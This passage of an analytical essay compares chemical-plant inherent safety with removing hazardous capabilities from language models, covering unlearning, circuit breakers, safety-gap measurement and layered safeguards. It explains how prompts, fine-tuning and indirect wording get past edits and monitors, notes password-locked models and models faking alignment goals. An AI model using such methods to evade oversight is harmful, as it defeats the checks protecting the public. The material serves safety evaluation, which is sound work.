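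| Defenders, clinicians and researchers | The public, against misuse | These users, and people who depend on their work | Lower test scores measured, practical harm conjectured | Narrows it to misuse |
| Related knowledge and new faults | The public, against misuse | Users with legitimate requests | Measured for lost knowledge and gibberish, conjectured for new dangerous abilities | Narrows it, unless a fault restores the named hazard |
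| Unedited models | The edited model's developer | The public, and the other models' developers | Availability measured, switching conjectured | Narrows it to one model |
| Full versions for authorised users | Authorised users, and the public while the full version is secure | Whoever guards it, and the public if it escapes | Restored capability measured, theft conjectured | Narrows it to the version without the capability |

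### Knowledge that comes back in the prompt

In a 2024 paper, Shumailov and colleagues named the first of these transfers "ununlearning". They point out that a language model can use information in a prompt even if that information was not in its training data. After a developer removes some knowledge from the weights, a user can therefore supply it again in a prompt, and for that conversation the model can behave as if it had never forgotten. This applies even to exact unlearning, which produces the same model as training without the unwanted data. They conclude that unlearning can control what a model learns in training but not what it does in use, so developers will still need content filters.

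Barez and colleagues cite the paper alongside research on extracting unlearned knowledge through the prompt, but the two cases have different implications for inherent safety. If a cleverly worded question brings out an unlearned fact, the fact was still in the weights and the edit was only a protective layer. The edit may have removed the fact completely, however, when the user has to supply it.

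O'Brien and colleagues measured this effect by testing filtered models with abstracts in the prompt. Circuit breakers did better than filtering in that test, so a protective layer can guard against a risk that removing the hazard does not.

Removing a capability benefits people whom an uninformed attacker might otherwise harm. An attacker who already has the right papers loses much less, so the developer, or whoever runs the model, now has to decide which documents users may submit. This is hard because a biology student and an attacker may upload the same paper. If the model has been downloaded, the developer cannot filter documents at all.

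Search tools could make the transfer larger, because the user would no longer need to know which document to supply. A model without hazardous knowledge but with access to a good search engine resembles the Dow plant with its chlorine pipeline, which doesn't need a large stock because it can get chlorine on demand. A developer could still say that the weights contain less hazardous knowledge, but couldn't extend that claim to the model and search engine together if they can answer the same dangerous questions as before.

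How often this would happen is still unknown. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models the right abstract, which made the task much easier than if the models had needed to find it themselves. A useful test would give the original and edited models the same search tools and compare how many hazardous tasks each could complete. The developer could then add input filters or restrict the search engine, but both would be protective layers.

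### Help that defenders and clinicians lose

Some people have a legitimate need for the knowledge that a developer wants to remove. Barez and colleagues point out that detailed information about software vulnerabilities is crucial to cybersecurity professionals but dangerous in other hands. A clinician treating an infection may need to know how the pathogen spreads, and a vaccine researcher may need to know much more. Editing the weights affects these users as much as it affects an attacker, because they all use the same weights.

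Barez and colleagues also warn of blind spots. A model edited to remove its knowledge of a type of security flaw may fail to recognise that flaw in new code, or may write it into a program. If a programmer relies on that model, the flaw could reach everyone who uses the program. The edit would then have made the model less useful for attacking software while increasing the amount of vulnerable software.

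Barez and colleagues suggest that keeping the model's other safeguards robust may also require some of the knowledge that the developer wants to remove. For instance, a model that screens requests for dangerous chemistry has to recognise the chemistry. The developer could use a separate, unedited model for the screening, but would then have to protect that model too.

These effects on defenders are plausible, but Barez and colleagues argue for them without measuring them. Researchers have measured the loss of related skills in tests. For example, after Zhu and colleagues edited Llama-3, its score on ordinary computer-security questions fell to guessing level. We can't infer from a test score how many flaws a security team will miss, since the team may have other tools or ask someone who knows. To measure the practical loss, researchers could give the edited model to some teams and the unedited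 model to similar teams, then compare how many flaws they find.

A large loss would mean that a claim of inherent safety covers misuse but not the harm from having fewer capable defenders. It would not show that the hazardous knowledge is still in the model, so the claim could be true even if the edit did more harm than good. One bleach manufacturer made a similar point to Scientific American about new ways of making bleach, asking "how safe is the community?" if the plant breaks down and there is no safe drinking water.

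### Damage to related knowledge

Removal can also damage knowledge that nobody meant to remove. The evidence for this transfer of risk is much better, and includes RMU's losses in introductory virology, REX's losses in biology and health, and the gibberish caused by circuit breakers. The affected users may have no interest in the removed subject. For example, someone asking about a common virus can get a worse answer because the developer tried to remove knowledge of a rare virus.

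The damage may extend beyond factual knowledge. Barez and colleagues suggest that removing a model's ability to produce harmful content might also weaken its grasp of context and nuance in related, harmless subjects. For example, a model might become worse at telling a real threat from one quoted in a news report. They say that unlearning can also interfere with a model's robustness, and that combining several safety techniques can worsen the loss of performance.

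The damage from repeated edits may add up. Developers often have to refine what they want to remove as people find new ways for a harmful capability to appear, and Barez and colleagues note that each new round starts with a model that earlier rounds have already degraded. If every round removed 1% of the remaining performance, 20 rounds would leave about 82% of the original. The real losses would depend on the method and the subject, and might not follow such a simple pattern. Still, a one-point drop on a general test after a single edit doesn't reliably predict how much performance a model would lose over years of editing.

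Most of these faults narrow the claim without defeating it. The developer can say that the model is inherently safer against one kind of misuse but less reliable for medicine or computer security. A fair comparison has to include both the user who only needs help with recipes, who may not notice the difference, and the medical student, who may have good reason to choose another model.

Barez and colleagues also describe a side effect that would be more serious. After a developer removes one way of making a dangerous chemical, the model might find another that is harder to detect, so the edit would have made the remaining danger less visible. If the named hazard were the ability to help make that chemical, this would defeat the claim of inherent safety. This too is a conjecture, but a developer can test it by checking whether the edited model can reach the same harmful result by any route,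 not just the one the edit was meant to remove.

### Users who choose another model

An attacker who finds that one model can't help may try another. The developer of the edited model gains, because its own product is less likely to contribute to an attack. The public gains only if the attacker has no equally good alternative or doesn't look for one. Otherwise, the risk moves to other models and their developers, much as Clorox's chlorine may have moved to its suppliers.

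Moonshot's hacking scores give a rough idea of how much an alternative can reduce the benefit: 90.5% for the uncut Kimi K3.1 Pro, 81% for the released version and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. For an attacker who would have used the uncut model and is willing to switch, the reduction is

90.5 − max(81, 85.7) = 4.8 percentage points

The cuts reduced the model's own score by 9.5 points, and an attacker who switches recovers about half of that loss. If an alternative had scored 90.5% or more, this attacker would have lost nothing. The calculation treats a test score as a measure of usefulness and ignores price, speed and other safeguards, so it illustrates the comparison but does not measure the remaining risk.

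The scores show that a capable alternative exists, but not that anyone switched to it. Some attackers may keep using a familiar model, and others may give up after one attempt. Legitimate users could also switch, particularly if the edit has damaged knowledge they need. If they moved to a model with weaker protections, the edit could expose them to other risks that the original model's developer had already reduced.

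None of this puts the removed capability back into the edited model, so the narrow claim about that model still holds. But a developer could not use that claim to argue that the public was safer without considering what other models people could download. The public would benefit more if several developers removed the same capability, because people would have fewer unedited models to switch to, although copies already downloaded would remain available.

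### A full version for authorised users

A developer can reduce the loss to defenders by keeping the capability available to people it trusts. Barez and colleagues argue that knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses needs access controls that depend on the context. For instance, a laboratory might publish a model without detailed virology and let approved vaccine researchers use a full version on its own servers. Modular methods such as GRAM and REX make this easier, because the developer can store the specialised parts separately and add them for authorised users.

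This is better for both groups as long as the access controls work, because approved researchers keep the help they need and everyone else uses a model with less hazardous knowledge. But the developer still has the hazard and must guard it. Somebody must check who qualifies, make sure a dismissed employee loses access, and notice when an approved user shares an account. These are procedural and active measures, and they can fail in the usual ways.

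A separate module could be easier to guard than a whole model, since fewer people need it and the developer can store it in one place. It could also be easier to steal, because an attacker who already had the public part would need only the missing part, which may be much smaller than the complete model. A stolen module could restore much of what was removed. In Jin and colleagues' test, putting the deleted experts back into REX's cleaned-up version of Qwen3.5 restored most of its biology score. The test did not measure the chance of theft, which depends on the laboratory's security and is a conjecture here.

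The developer can still claim that the public version is inherently safer for the people who use it. But the hazard remains in the laboratory's whole operation, which includes the full version. If the module becomes public, anyone with the matching model can restore the capability, and the claim no longer holds. Deleting every copy of the module removes this risk but also takes the capability away from the researchers it was meant for.

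## How inherent safety is measured in plants and in models

A developer who claims to have removed a capability from a model should be able to say how much of the hazard is left. Chemical engineers have tried to measure inherent safety since the early 1990s without agreeing on a method, and most of their difficulties also arise with language models.

### Scoring a design

An inherent safety index gives each design points for its hazards. Edwards and Lawrence published a prototype in 1993 for comparing different chemical routes to the same product. Heikkilä's Inherent Safety Index, from 1999, covers more hazards and suits the early stages of design, when engineers know which chemicals they will use but have not drawn up the plant in detail. It adds two scores:

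total = chemical score + process score

The chemical score depends on how flammable, explosive, toxic and corrosive the materials are, and on how much heat their reactions give off. The process score depends on the quantity of material, its temperature and pressure, the type of equipment and how the parts of the process fit together. More points mean more hazard. Engineers score the worst case, so one very toxic ingredient can set the toxicity score for the whole plant. Most of the points depend on what the plant contains and how it runs, so adding an alarm does little to lower the total.

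Adding the points together is harder to justify. Suppose design A scores 2 for fire and 6 for toxicity, while design B scores 5 for fire and 4 for toxicity. If both hazards count equally, A is safer:

A: 2 + 6 = 8

B: 5 + 4 = 9

If toxicity counts double, B is safer:

A: 2 + (2 × 6) = 14

B: 5 + (2 × 4) = 13

The two designs score the same when one point of toxicity counts as much as one and a half points of fire. Changing the weights can therefore change which design ranks as safer, even though neither plant has changed. A fire mainly threatens people on the site, while a toxic cloud can drift into a town, so whoever sets the weights is partly deciding whose safety matters more.

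An index with no explicit weights can still count some hazards more than others, because its scales have different ranges. Heikkilä's toxicity scale runs from 0 to 6 and the flammability scale from 0 to 4, so the most toxic material adds 50% more points than the most flammable one. Points can also hide large differences. If 300 tonnes of a material scores 4 and 30 tonnes scores 2, a tenfold cut in the amount that could escape only halves the score.

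According to CCPS, engineers had reached no consensus by 2010 on how to measure inherent safety, and a primary reason was the difficulty of weighting different hazards. A single number has to combine fires, explosions, immediate and long-term poisoning, and environmental damage, and no calculation can settle how much each should count. CCPS suggested instead ranking the options separately for each hazard, then using decision analysis, a family of formal methods for making trade-offs, to choose between them in a specific situation. Unless one design is better for every hazard, somebody still has to weigh the hazards, but people who disagree with the weights can see what difference they make.

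A developer who reports a single safety score for a model also chooses weights, perhaps without noticing. An average over all WMDP questions gives more weight to the subjects with more questions, whether or not those subjects are more dangerous.

### Counting accidents

A regulator could instead count accidents. If inherently safer technology works, places that make companies consider it should eventually have fewer or milder accidents. EPA has examined accident records for this purpose several times, and its interpretation has changed along with its policy.

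In 2017 EPA issued a rule that would have made refineries, paper mills and chemical manufacturers analyse safer alternatives. Most of the rule's key provisions never took effect, according to the agency's history of the programme. In 2019 EPA compared national accident rates with those in states and localities that already had similar requirements. Rates in those places were no lower, so it concluded that a national requirement would probably not reduce accidents and repealed the requirement. It decided it could do more by getting a subset of facilities to comply better with the existing rules.

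In 2022 EPA looked at New Jersey again and decided that the comparison could not support that conclusion. The relevant industries there had between zero and two accidents a year, too few to show whether the state's requirement worked. The agency gave more weight to the views of the Chemical Safety Board and other researchers, to case studies and to its own technical judgement. It restored the requirement in a stronger form in 2024.

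The statistical point made in 2022 was sound. Suppose the requirement halves a state's accident rate from an average of one a year, so that the state expects five accidents in ten years instead of ten. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, a state without the requirement would still have five or fewer in ten years about 7% of the time, and none in a single year about 37% of the time. Finding no difference in numbers this small is therefore weak evidence that the requirement does nothing, and no evidence that it helps.

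In February 2026, the EPA proposed dropping the requirement for existing plants and keeping an initial analysis for new processes. It argued that most plants already prevent accidents well. Accidents at registered facilities fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of facilities fell from 12,396 to 11,510, so the rate dropped from about 11.9 to 7.0 accidents per thousand facilities. However, *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years. Both trends could be real if they cover different events or years, since total reportable accidents can fall while those that hurt people rise.

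EPA also notes that most accidents with effects beyond the site happened at facilities outside the group with the strictest duties under the 2024 rule. That group had 91 of the 335 such accidents from 2014 to 2023, but it contained only 662 facilities, less than 6% of the total. Its facilities therefore averaged about six times as many of these accidents as the others. This comparison is partly circular, because the 2024 rule put some facilities in the group for having had an accident.

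These figures can't show what a national requirement achieves, because no such requirement has ever been in force. The 2024 rule gives companies until 10 May 2027 to comply. EPA is right that no specific data show a benefit, but nobody has been able to collect any yet. The agency has asked the public how it could get better data.

More data would be of limited help. An inherently safer design often makes accidents smaller without making them rarer. Replacing a truck of toxic gas with small cylinders, for example, could cause more leaks each year but make the worst possible leak smaller. If a law only requires an analysis, accident rates could also stay the same because companies did the analysis and kept their old designs. Earthjustice counts 113 deaths in more than 2,800 incidents at covered facilities since 2004. These figures are a good reason to want better protection, but they can't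 show which kind would have worked.

Harvard EELP's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) records that the agency extended the comment period to 11 May. In *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year, but the change was still a proposal in late September.

### What four measurements of a model can miss

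Language models have even less of a track record. Nobody has counted the attacks that succeeded against an unedited model and would have failed against an edited one. Developers therefore have to measure the model itself, which is more like scoring a design than counting accidents. The table lists the main ways to do this.

| Measurement | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP accuracy | How often the model picks the right answer to questions related to weapons | Knowledge the model has but doesn't use in the test, and skill at combining facts |
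| Attack success rate | How often testers get a harmful answer | Attacks nobody tried, and whether the answers were correct |
| Internal probe | Whether a small classifier can read the information from the model's representations | Information in a form the classifier can't read |
| Recovery curve | How quickly the capability returns with further training | Other training data and settings, and facts that a user supplies in the prompt |

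Attack success rate can understate or overstate how much dangerous knowledge a model has. A model with circuit breakers may score close to zero while keeping all its knowledge. A model that has lost its knowledge of a subject may still agree to help and then write confident nonsense. If the evaluator judges only whether an answer sounds helpful and specific, the second model looks more dangerous than the first.

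A researcher makes an internal probe by training a small classifier to read information from a model's representations, such as which of four answers is right. A probe can detect knowledge that the model never expresses, so it seems well suited to checking whether an edit removed anything. But a successful probe may have learned part of the subject from its own training examples, which the researcher can check by training the same kind of probe on a model that never learned the subject. If a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that this classifier could not read.

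A recovery curve plots a model's score against the amount of further training, so it shows more than a single score at the end. Suppose an edited model and a model that never learned the subject both score 28% before retraining and 60% after 1,000 steps. If the edited model had already reached 55% after 50 steps, when the other was at 30%, most of the knowledge was probably still in its weights after the edit, even though the matching final scores suggest that it was removed. The curve covers only the training that somebody tried, and an attacker may find settings that recover the knowledge faster.

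These measurements are most useful together. A low WMDP score can mean that hazardous knowledge was removed or only hidden, and a slow recovery curve suggests that it was removed.

### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* combines two measurements and compares them before and after testers remove a model's safeguards. The toolkit's developers knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, so they estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" indirectly:

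E = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = E after removal − E before removal

Accuracy is the model's score on WMDP. The toolkit records the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, even when the model would otherwise refuse to answer. Compliance is the share of requests the model fulfils from a separate set of 1,111 dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The developers published the requests without answers.

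They tried this on Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. However, most of the original models fulfilled fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, while models without safeguards fulfilled up to 95%. With safeguards, E stayed below 0.05 for most models regardless of size, but without them it grew with model size. A developer who measured E only with the safeguards on would therefore have seen almost no difference between a small model and a far more knowledgeable one.

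The formula uses raw accuracy, which includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows nothing about the subject and guesses at random. Its accuracy is 25%. If its compliance rises from 4% to 95% when testers remove the safeguards, its gap is

0.25 × 0.95 − 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.23

The model appears to have a substantial hidden capability, although it has no dangerous knowledge to reveal. Correcting accuracy for guessing solves this problem, using (accuracy − 25)/75 with accuracy in percent. The table uses the same compliance figures for every model and the approximate accuracies of the smallest and largest Llama-3 models.

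| Model | Accuracy | Gap with raw accuracy | Gap corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant knowledge | 25% | 0.23 | 0 |
| Smallest Llama-3 | 55% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Largest Llama-3 | 85% | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The largest model's gap is about one and a half times the smallest model's on raw accuracy, and twice the smallest model's after correcting for guessing. Raw accuracy therefore understates how much the gap grows with model size.

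Guessing also makes a good edit look worse. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's accuracy from 65% to 30%, and compliance without safeguards is 95% before and after. With raw accuracy, E falls by about half, from 0.62 to 0.29. With accuracy corrected for guessing, it falls by seven-eighths, from 0.51 to 0.06. Even a perfect deletion could not bring the uncorrected E much below 0.24.

Multiplying two averages is also accurate only if knowledge and willingness are unrelated. If a model knows half the answers and fulfils half the requests, the formula gives 0.25. But the true figure could be anywhere from 0, if the model fulfils only the requests it can't answer correctly, to 0.5, if it fulfils only those it can. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* calls its measure a proxy and warns that it may overestimate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at WMDP's harmless ones.

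Multiple-choice accuracy can also miss damage to a model's writing. One method of removing safeguards made answers to harmless trivia 10 to 30 percentage points worse, but WMDP scores did not clearly reflect this. A model could therefore keep its multiple-choice score while becoming less useful to an attacker.

For a claim of inherent safety, E after removal matters more than the gap. The gap measures how much of a model's safety comes from its removable safeguards, while E after removal estimates the hazard that remains when they have failed, which is the subject of the first of the four tests. The gap is zero for a model with a lot of dangerous knowledge and no safeguards, because testers have nothing to remove, and also for a model with no dangerous knowledge, once the score is corrected for guessing.

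This works for an edit only if testers also try to remove it. If they remove refusals but leave circuit breakers in place, E will still be low, and the developer might mistake a protective layer for a smaller hazard. The Llama-3 and Qwen models in the study had only ordinary safety training, so the published results don't show how the measure behaves on models with representation-level defences. A tester could find out by running a recovery test first and then calculating E.

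### What failed attacks can prove

Suppose testers send an edited model 1,000 attack prompts, chosen at random from some large collection, and none of them produces a harmful answer. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper limit for p, set that chance to 5%:

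(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 failures, the upper limit is about 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of tests this size would produce at least one success.

A limit of 0.3% is less reassuring than a measured rate of 0%. If the true rate were 0.3%, someone who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million failed attempts in a row. The same arithmetic applies to a chemical plant, where ten years without an accident are consistent with an average of up to 0.3 accidents a year, or about one every three years.

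The calculation also assumes that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test, but attackers choose their prompts deliberately. They read about what worked on other models, change prompts that nearly succeeded, and share the ones that work.

Suppose a combination lock has 10,000 possible codes and only one opens it. A tester who tries 1,000 codes at random will probably fail, and may correctly report that a random code works less than 0.3% of the time. But someone who knows the code will open the lock on the first try. Le and colleagues' password-protected models work like this, and random testing would almost never find the password.

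Testers can also overestimate how many independent attempts they have made. If 1,000 prompts are variations on ten ideas, and each idea either works or doesn't, the test is closer to ten trials than to 1,000. The upper limit on the chance that a new idea of the same kind will work is then about 26%.

Testers who adapt to the model provide better evidence than random prompts do, but we can't use their failures to calculate a limit on what another attacker might achieve. Their failures show only that people with certain skills, tools and time did not succeed. That is still useful, particularly if the testers were better equipped than the attackers the developer is worried about. A single success is stronger evidence, because it proves that the model still had the capability, provided the testers did not supply the missing knowledge themselves.

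Recovery tests have the same limitation. If testers try 40 training settings and none restores the capability, a 41st still might. They should report the most capability any setting recovered, rather than the average, because an attacker will use whichever setting works best.

Failed attacks alone can't establish inherent safety, however many there are. Records of what went into the training data are more direct evidence, so filtering that data has an advantage over editing the model's internals even when the two score equally well on tests.

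### What a report should contain

In 2025 *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public evidence that the leading developers of open-weight models had rigorously tested them with their safeguards removed. Meta described risk evaluations for Llama without giving the methods or results, Alibaba published a brief test of how Qwen-2.5 responded to harmful requests, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its models. In 2026 Moonshot gave more useful information by comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking scores with and without the training material that had been removed.

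A developer who wants to claim inherent safety needs to publish more than any of these. At a minimum, the report should include:

- the hazard, the model that the developer is using for comparison, and whether users will be able to change the weights
- separate scores for each kind of hazardous knowledge, corrected for guessing, for both models
- the same scores after testers have removed every safeguard they can, along with compliance before and after
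- recovery curves for harmful and harmless retraining, with the amount of data, the number of settings tried and the largest recovery found
- the number of failed attacks, how testers chose them, how many were truly different and whether the testers could adapt
- losses in related harmless subjects, and what the model can still do when a user supplies the missing facts

The report should also say in advance what result would count against the claim. Otherwise a developer can explain away each recovered capability as new learning. For example, the developer could commit to withdrawing the claim if the edited model relearns a subject in less than half the time it takes a model without the knowledge to learn it. The threshold is a matter of judgement, but choosing it before the test makes it harder to adjust afterwards.

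If the results are good, the developer could write something like, "Compared with the same model trained on unfiltered text, this model stores less knowledge about hazardous biology. People who download it need about as much data and training to add that knowledge as they would with a model that never had it." This claim is much narrower than saying the model is safe, and an outside researcher could check every part of it.

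Comparing the edited model with one that never had the knowledge is the expensive part. The developer of a very large model could instead pretrain two smaller models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, but would have to assume that the results apply to the large model. For factual knowledge, even a small developer could afford to include Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts.

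## What an edit is worth if it counts as a protective layer

An edit that fails the tests for inherent safety may still prevent a lot of harm. Every chemical plant depends on protective layers, and process engineers use a standard method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how much credit to give each one. Several companies developed early versions in the 1990s, and CCPS published the first textbook in 2001. LOPA can also be applied to an edit, although some of the arithmetic is no longer valid when the threat is a person.

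### How engineers credit a layer

LOPA covers one accident scenario at a time, such as a control fault that sends too much liquid into a vessel. According to *LOPA*, an article in AIChE's magazine CEP, a safeguard counts as a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer prevents the harm when it works as designed. An independent layer shares no components with the other layers and doesn't depend on whatever started the scenario. For a layer to be auditable, the company needs documented evidence that it is effective and independent (Chambers 2016, *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*).

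The analyst also gives each layer a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when the scenario calls for it. Kazarians and Busby (2018), in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry*, list typical values of 0.1 for a safety interlock or a person responding to an alarm, and 0.01 for a spring-operated relief valve. In its simplest form, the calculation is

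accident frequency = frequency of the initial fault × failure probability of each layer

Suppose a control fault happens once in ten years and could kill one person. With an alarm response and a relief valve, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years. That just meets Kazarians and Busby's example target for a single death, so the company's rules would require no more layers.

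The list of conditions has since grown to seven. The table applies them to an edit such as RR, the main form of circuit breaker.

| Condition | What engineers require | How an edit does |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Shares nothing with other layers or the initial fault | Doubtful, because refusal training uses the same weights |
| Functionality | Can prevent the harm by itself | Yes, for content like its training data |
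| Integrity | Reduces the risk by a known amount | Only against attacks that somebody has measured |
| Reliability | Works whenever needed, and only then | Always on, but can garble harmless answers |
| Auditability | Somebody can test it regularly | Yes, with attacks and recovery tests |
| Access security | Controls prevent unauthorised changes | Yes on the developer's servers, no after a download |
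| Management of change | Somebody reviews every change that could affect it | Needs a new test after each round of fine-tuning |

William Bridges and Art Dowell, both principal authors of the 2001 textbook, complain in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) that analysts often copy a failure probability from a list without checking that it holds at their own plant. Relief valves are their best example. Several companies found that the valve itself failed on 0.1% to 2% of demands. But 1% to 4% of the time, the relief valve was cut off because somebody had shut a neighbouring valve that was tagged as sealed open. The committee behind a later textbook therefore set the failure probability of the whole arrangement at 0.1 unless a site could prove that its own was lower.

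An edit's attack success rate measures only how well the edit works, but the protective layer also includes whatever stops people from changing the weights. An edit does have one advantage over an outside filter, because nobody can leave it switched off by mistake once the developer has merged it into the weights.

### Two safeguards that each fail once in ten attempts

Suppose a hosted model has refusal training and an edit, and each fails on one harmful request in ten. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail on

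0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

of requests, or one in a hundred. Now suppose that 30% of each safeguard's failures share a cause, such as an unusual way of wording requests that neither set of training data covered. Both then fail together on 3% of requests. Each also fails on another 7% for reasons of its own, and those failures coincide only by chance. The joint rate is about

0.03 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0349

or 3.5 in a hundred, which is three and a half times the independent figure.

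Nearly all of the failure rate of 3.5 in a hundred comes from the shared cause, so adding more safeguards with the same weakness would lower it very little. A third one would lower it only to 0.03 + 0.07³, or about 3.0 in a hundred. An outside filter that also fails once in ten attempts, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to 0.35 in a hundred.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a general formula for two safeguards that face the same input:

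joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate failure probabilities and ρ is the correlation between the failures. When p₁ and p₂ are both 0.1, the probability that both safeguards fail is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. That is 1 in 100 if ρ is 0, 3.5 in 100 if ρ is 0.28, as in the example, and 10 in 100 if ρ is 1, where the second safeguard adds nothing. At 3.5 in 100, the edit still stops about two-thirds of the requests that get past refusal training.

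Engineers are strict about layers that share a component. Chambers, who assessed LOPA studies for HSE's laboratory, explains that HSE gives no credit for an operator's response to an alarm if the operator relies on the same sensor as the control system. Bridges and colleagues have seen companies divide one safety system into two on paper to get a lower failure probability, although both halves depended on the same logic unit. They say that when layers aren't independent, an analyst can't use LOPA and needs a method that models the shared causes, such as a fault tree. An engineer might well count refusal training and an edit to the same weights as a single layer.

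### Failures that somebody chooses

Failure probabilities for plant equipment come from records of how often it has failed. If a relief valve sticks on one demand in a hundred, a person's wish to cause an explosion does not change that rate. A safeguard on a language model may also fail on one harmful request in a hundred, but an attacker can search for a request that gets through, use it repeatedly and share it with others.

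Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider probabilistic risk analysis impractical for systems built on language models, particularly when adversaries adapt. The analysis requires a list of everything that could go wrong and how often, and nobody has such a list. They instead recommend qualitative strategies from other fields, including using several layers of defence without multiplying the layers' failure probabilities.

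Multiplying failure rates can also overstate the protection against an attacker. If two independent safeguards each fail once in ten attempts, getting past both at once takes 100 attempts on average. An attacker who can tell which safeguard stopped an attempt, and can work on them one at a time, may need only 20, ten for each. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite research in which attackers defeated a series of safeguards this way.

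Their measurements show how much a safeguard's failure probability can depend on the attacker. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model that is fairly easy to attack. One attack succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected model and 3% of the time when a separate guard model screened requests and answers. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the same guard 19% of the time. A developer who had recorded a failure probability of 0.03 from the first attack would have underestimated the second attack's success rate by a factor of six.

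The figures are still useful for ranking two designs that face the same attack, and for accidental demands, such as when an ordinary user's innocent question leads towards harmful content. But a failure probability for an edit means little unless the developer also reports the attack it was measured against.

### Does an edit fail independently of refusal training?

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that many models encode refusal roughly as a single direction in their representations, so an attack that suppresses this direction disables refusal. The paper argues for several independent pathways to refusal instead. An edit could provide another pathway, but only if it doesn't depend on the same direction.

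Edits and refusal can also interfere with each other. Wertheizer and colleagues tried their representation-level defence at different depths in Mistral-7B. When they applied it 43% to 47% of the way through the layers, the model became unusable. They think the defence disrupted the model's safety representations just as they were forming. When they applied it much later, the model became more willing to answer everything, including attacks. An edit in the wrong place may therefore weaken the refusal training it was meant to back up.

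Even so, RR seems to add a good deal of protection against prompts. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, attacks succeeded about a tenth as often after RR as with refusal training alone. So RR failed in roughly one of every ten cases where refusal training had already failed. Analysts need this conditional rate because it already includes any shared weaknesses that those attacks exposed. The estimate is rough because it compares averages over nine attacks, and the edit itself may have changed how the model refuses.

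Refusal training and RR are both in the weights, so one round of fine-tuning can remove both. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, tampering defeated models with either defence. The two are close to a single layer against someone who holds the weights, though they are at least partly separate against someone who can only send text.

An output filter on the developer's servers has a better claim to independence because it runs on separate weights, which fine-tuning the main model doesn't change. But a filter and an edit may both be trained on the same examples of harm, as were RR and the classifier Zou and colleagues built for comparison. If those examples leave out a kind of harm, both safeguards may miss it.

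### Shared blind spots in existing safeguards

A safety monitor with its own weights can still fail on the same requests as the model it monitors, as Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne took 647 harmful requests and worded each in three ways, from blunt to indirect, without changing what it asked for. The open-weight model Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of them when the wording was blunt and 340 when it was indirect.

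Karne then tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless requests. Four were separate models that read the request, and three read Gemma's internal activity. All seven caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. Gemma refused the blunt wording of 344 requests but answered a softer one. The best monitor missed 153 of these and the worst missed 321. Of the 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed requests together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. All seven together, with the same 1% limit on false alarms for the whole group, missed 184 requests, more than the best one missed alone.

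Gemma and the monitors seem to share this weakness because both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. An edit trained on bluntly harmful text might have it too. RR could do better, because it responds to representations of the answer as well as the request, and a politely worded request can still lead to an explicit answer. Karne did not test edited models, so both points are guesses. The study does suggest that developers can reduce a shared weakness. After Karne trained one monitor on all three wordings, the share it caught of the requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%.

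Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked their seven safeguards as a complete stack. Wherever the data allowed a clear comparison, the stack let through more attacks than they had predicted from measuring the safeguards separately. It also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. The stack didn't include an edit to the weights, but the result suggests that a developer who adds one can't rely on multiplying separately measured rates. The developer would need to test the whole combination, including how often it refuses harmless requests.

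### Dung and Mai on shared failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask to what extent alignment methods fail under the same conditions. They point out that if ten safeguards each have a 0.1 probability of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

They compare seven alignment methods against seven general failure modes, by argument rather than experiment. The methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to teach refusal that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and representation engineering, which they take to include circuit breakers. Their table lists five failure modes for RLHF and two for representation engineering. RLHF shares both of those two: a model might learn early in training to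 fake the goals its developers want, or it might apply the lessons of safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

On this analysis, an edit would help in three conditions where RLHF fails, such as when a model becomes so capable that people can no longer judge its answers. But the count is uncertain because Dung and Mai contradict their own table when they write that representation engineering is prone only to the first of its two failure modes. They also write that there is no evidence it significantly reduces performance, but circuit breakers have since turned out to garble many harmless answers.

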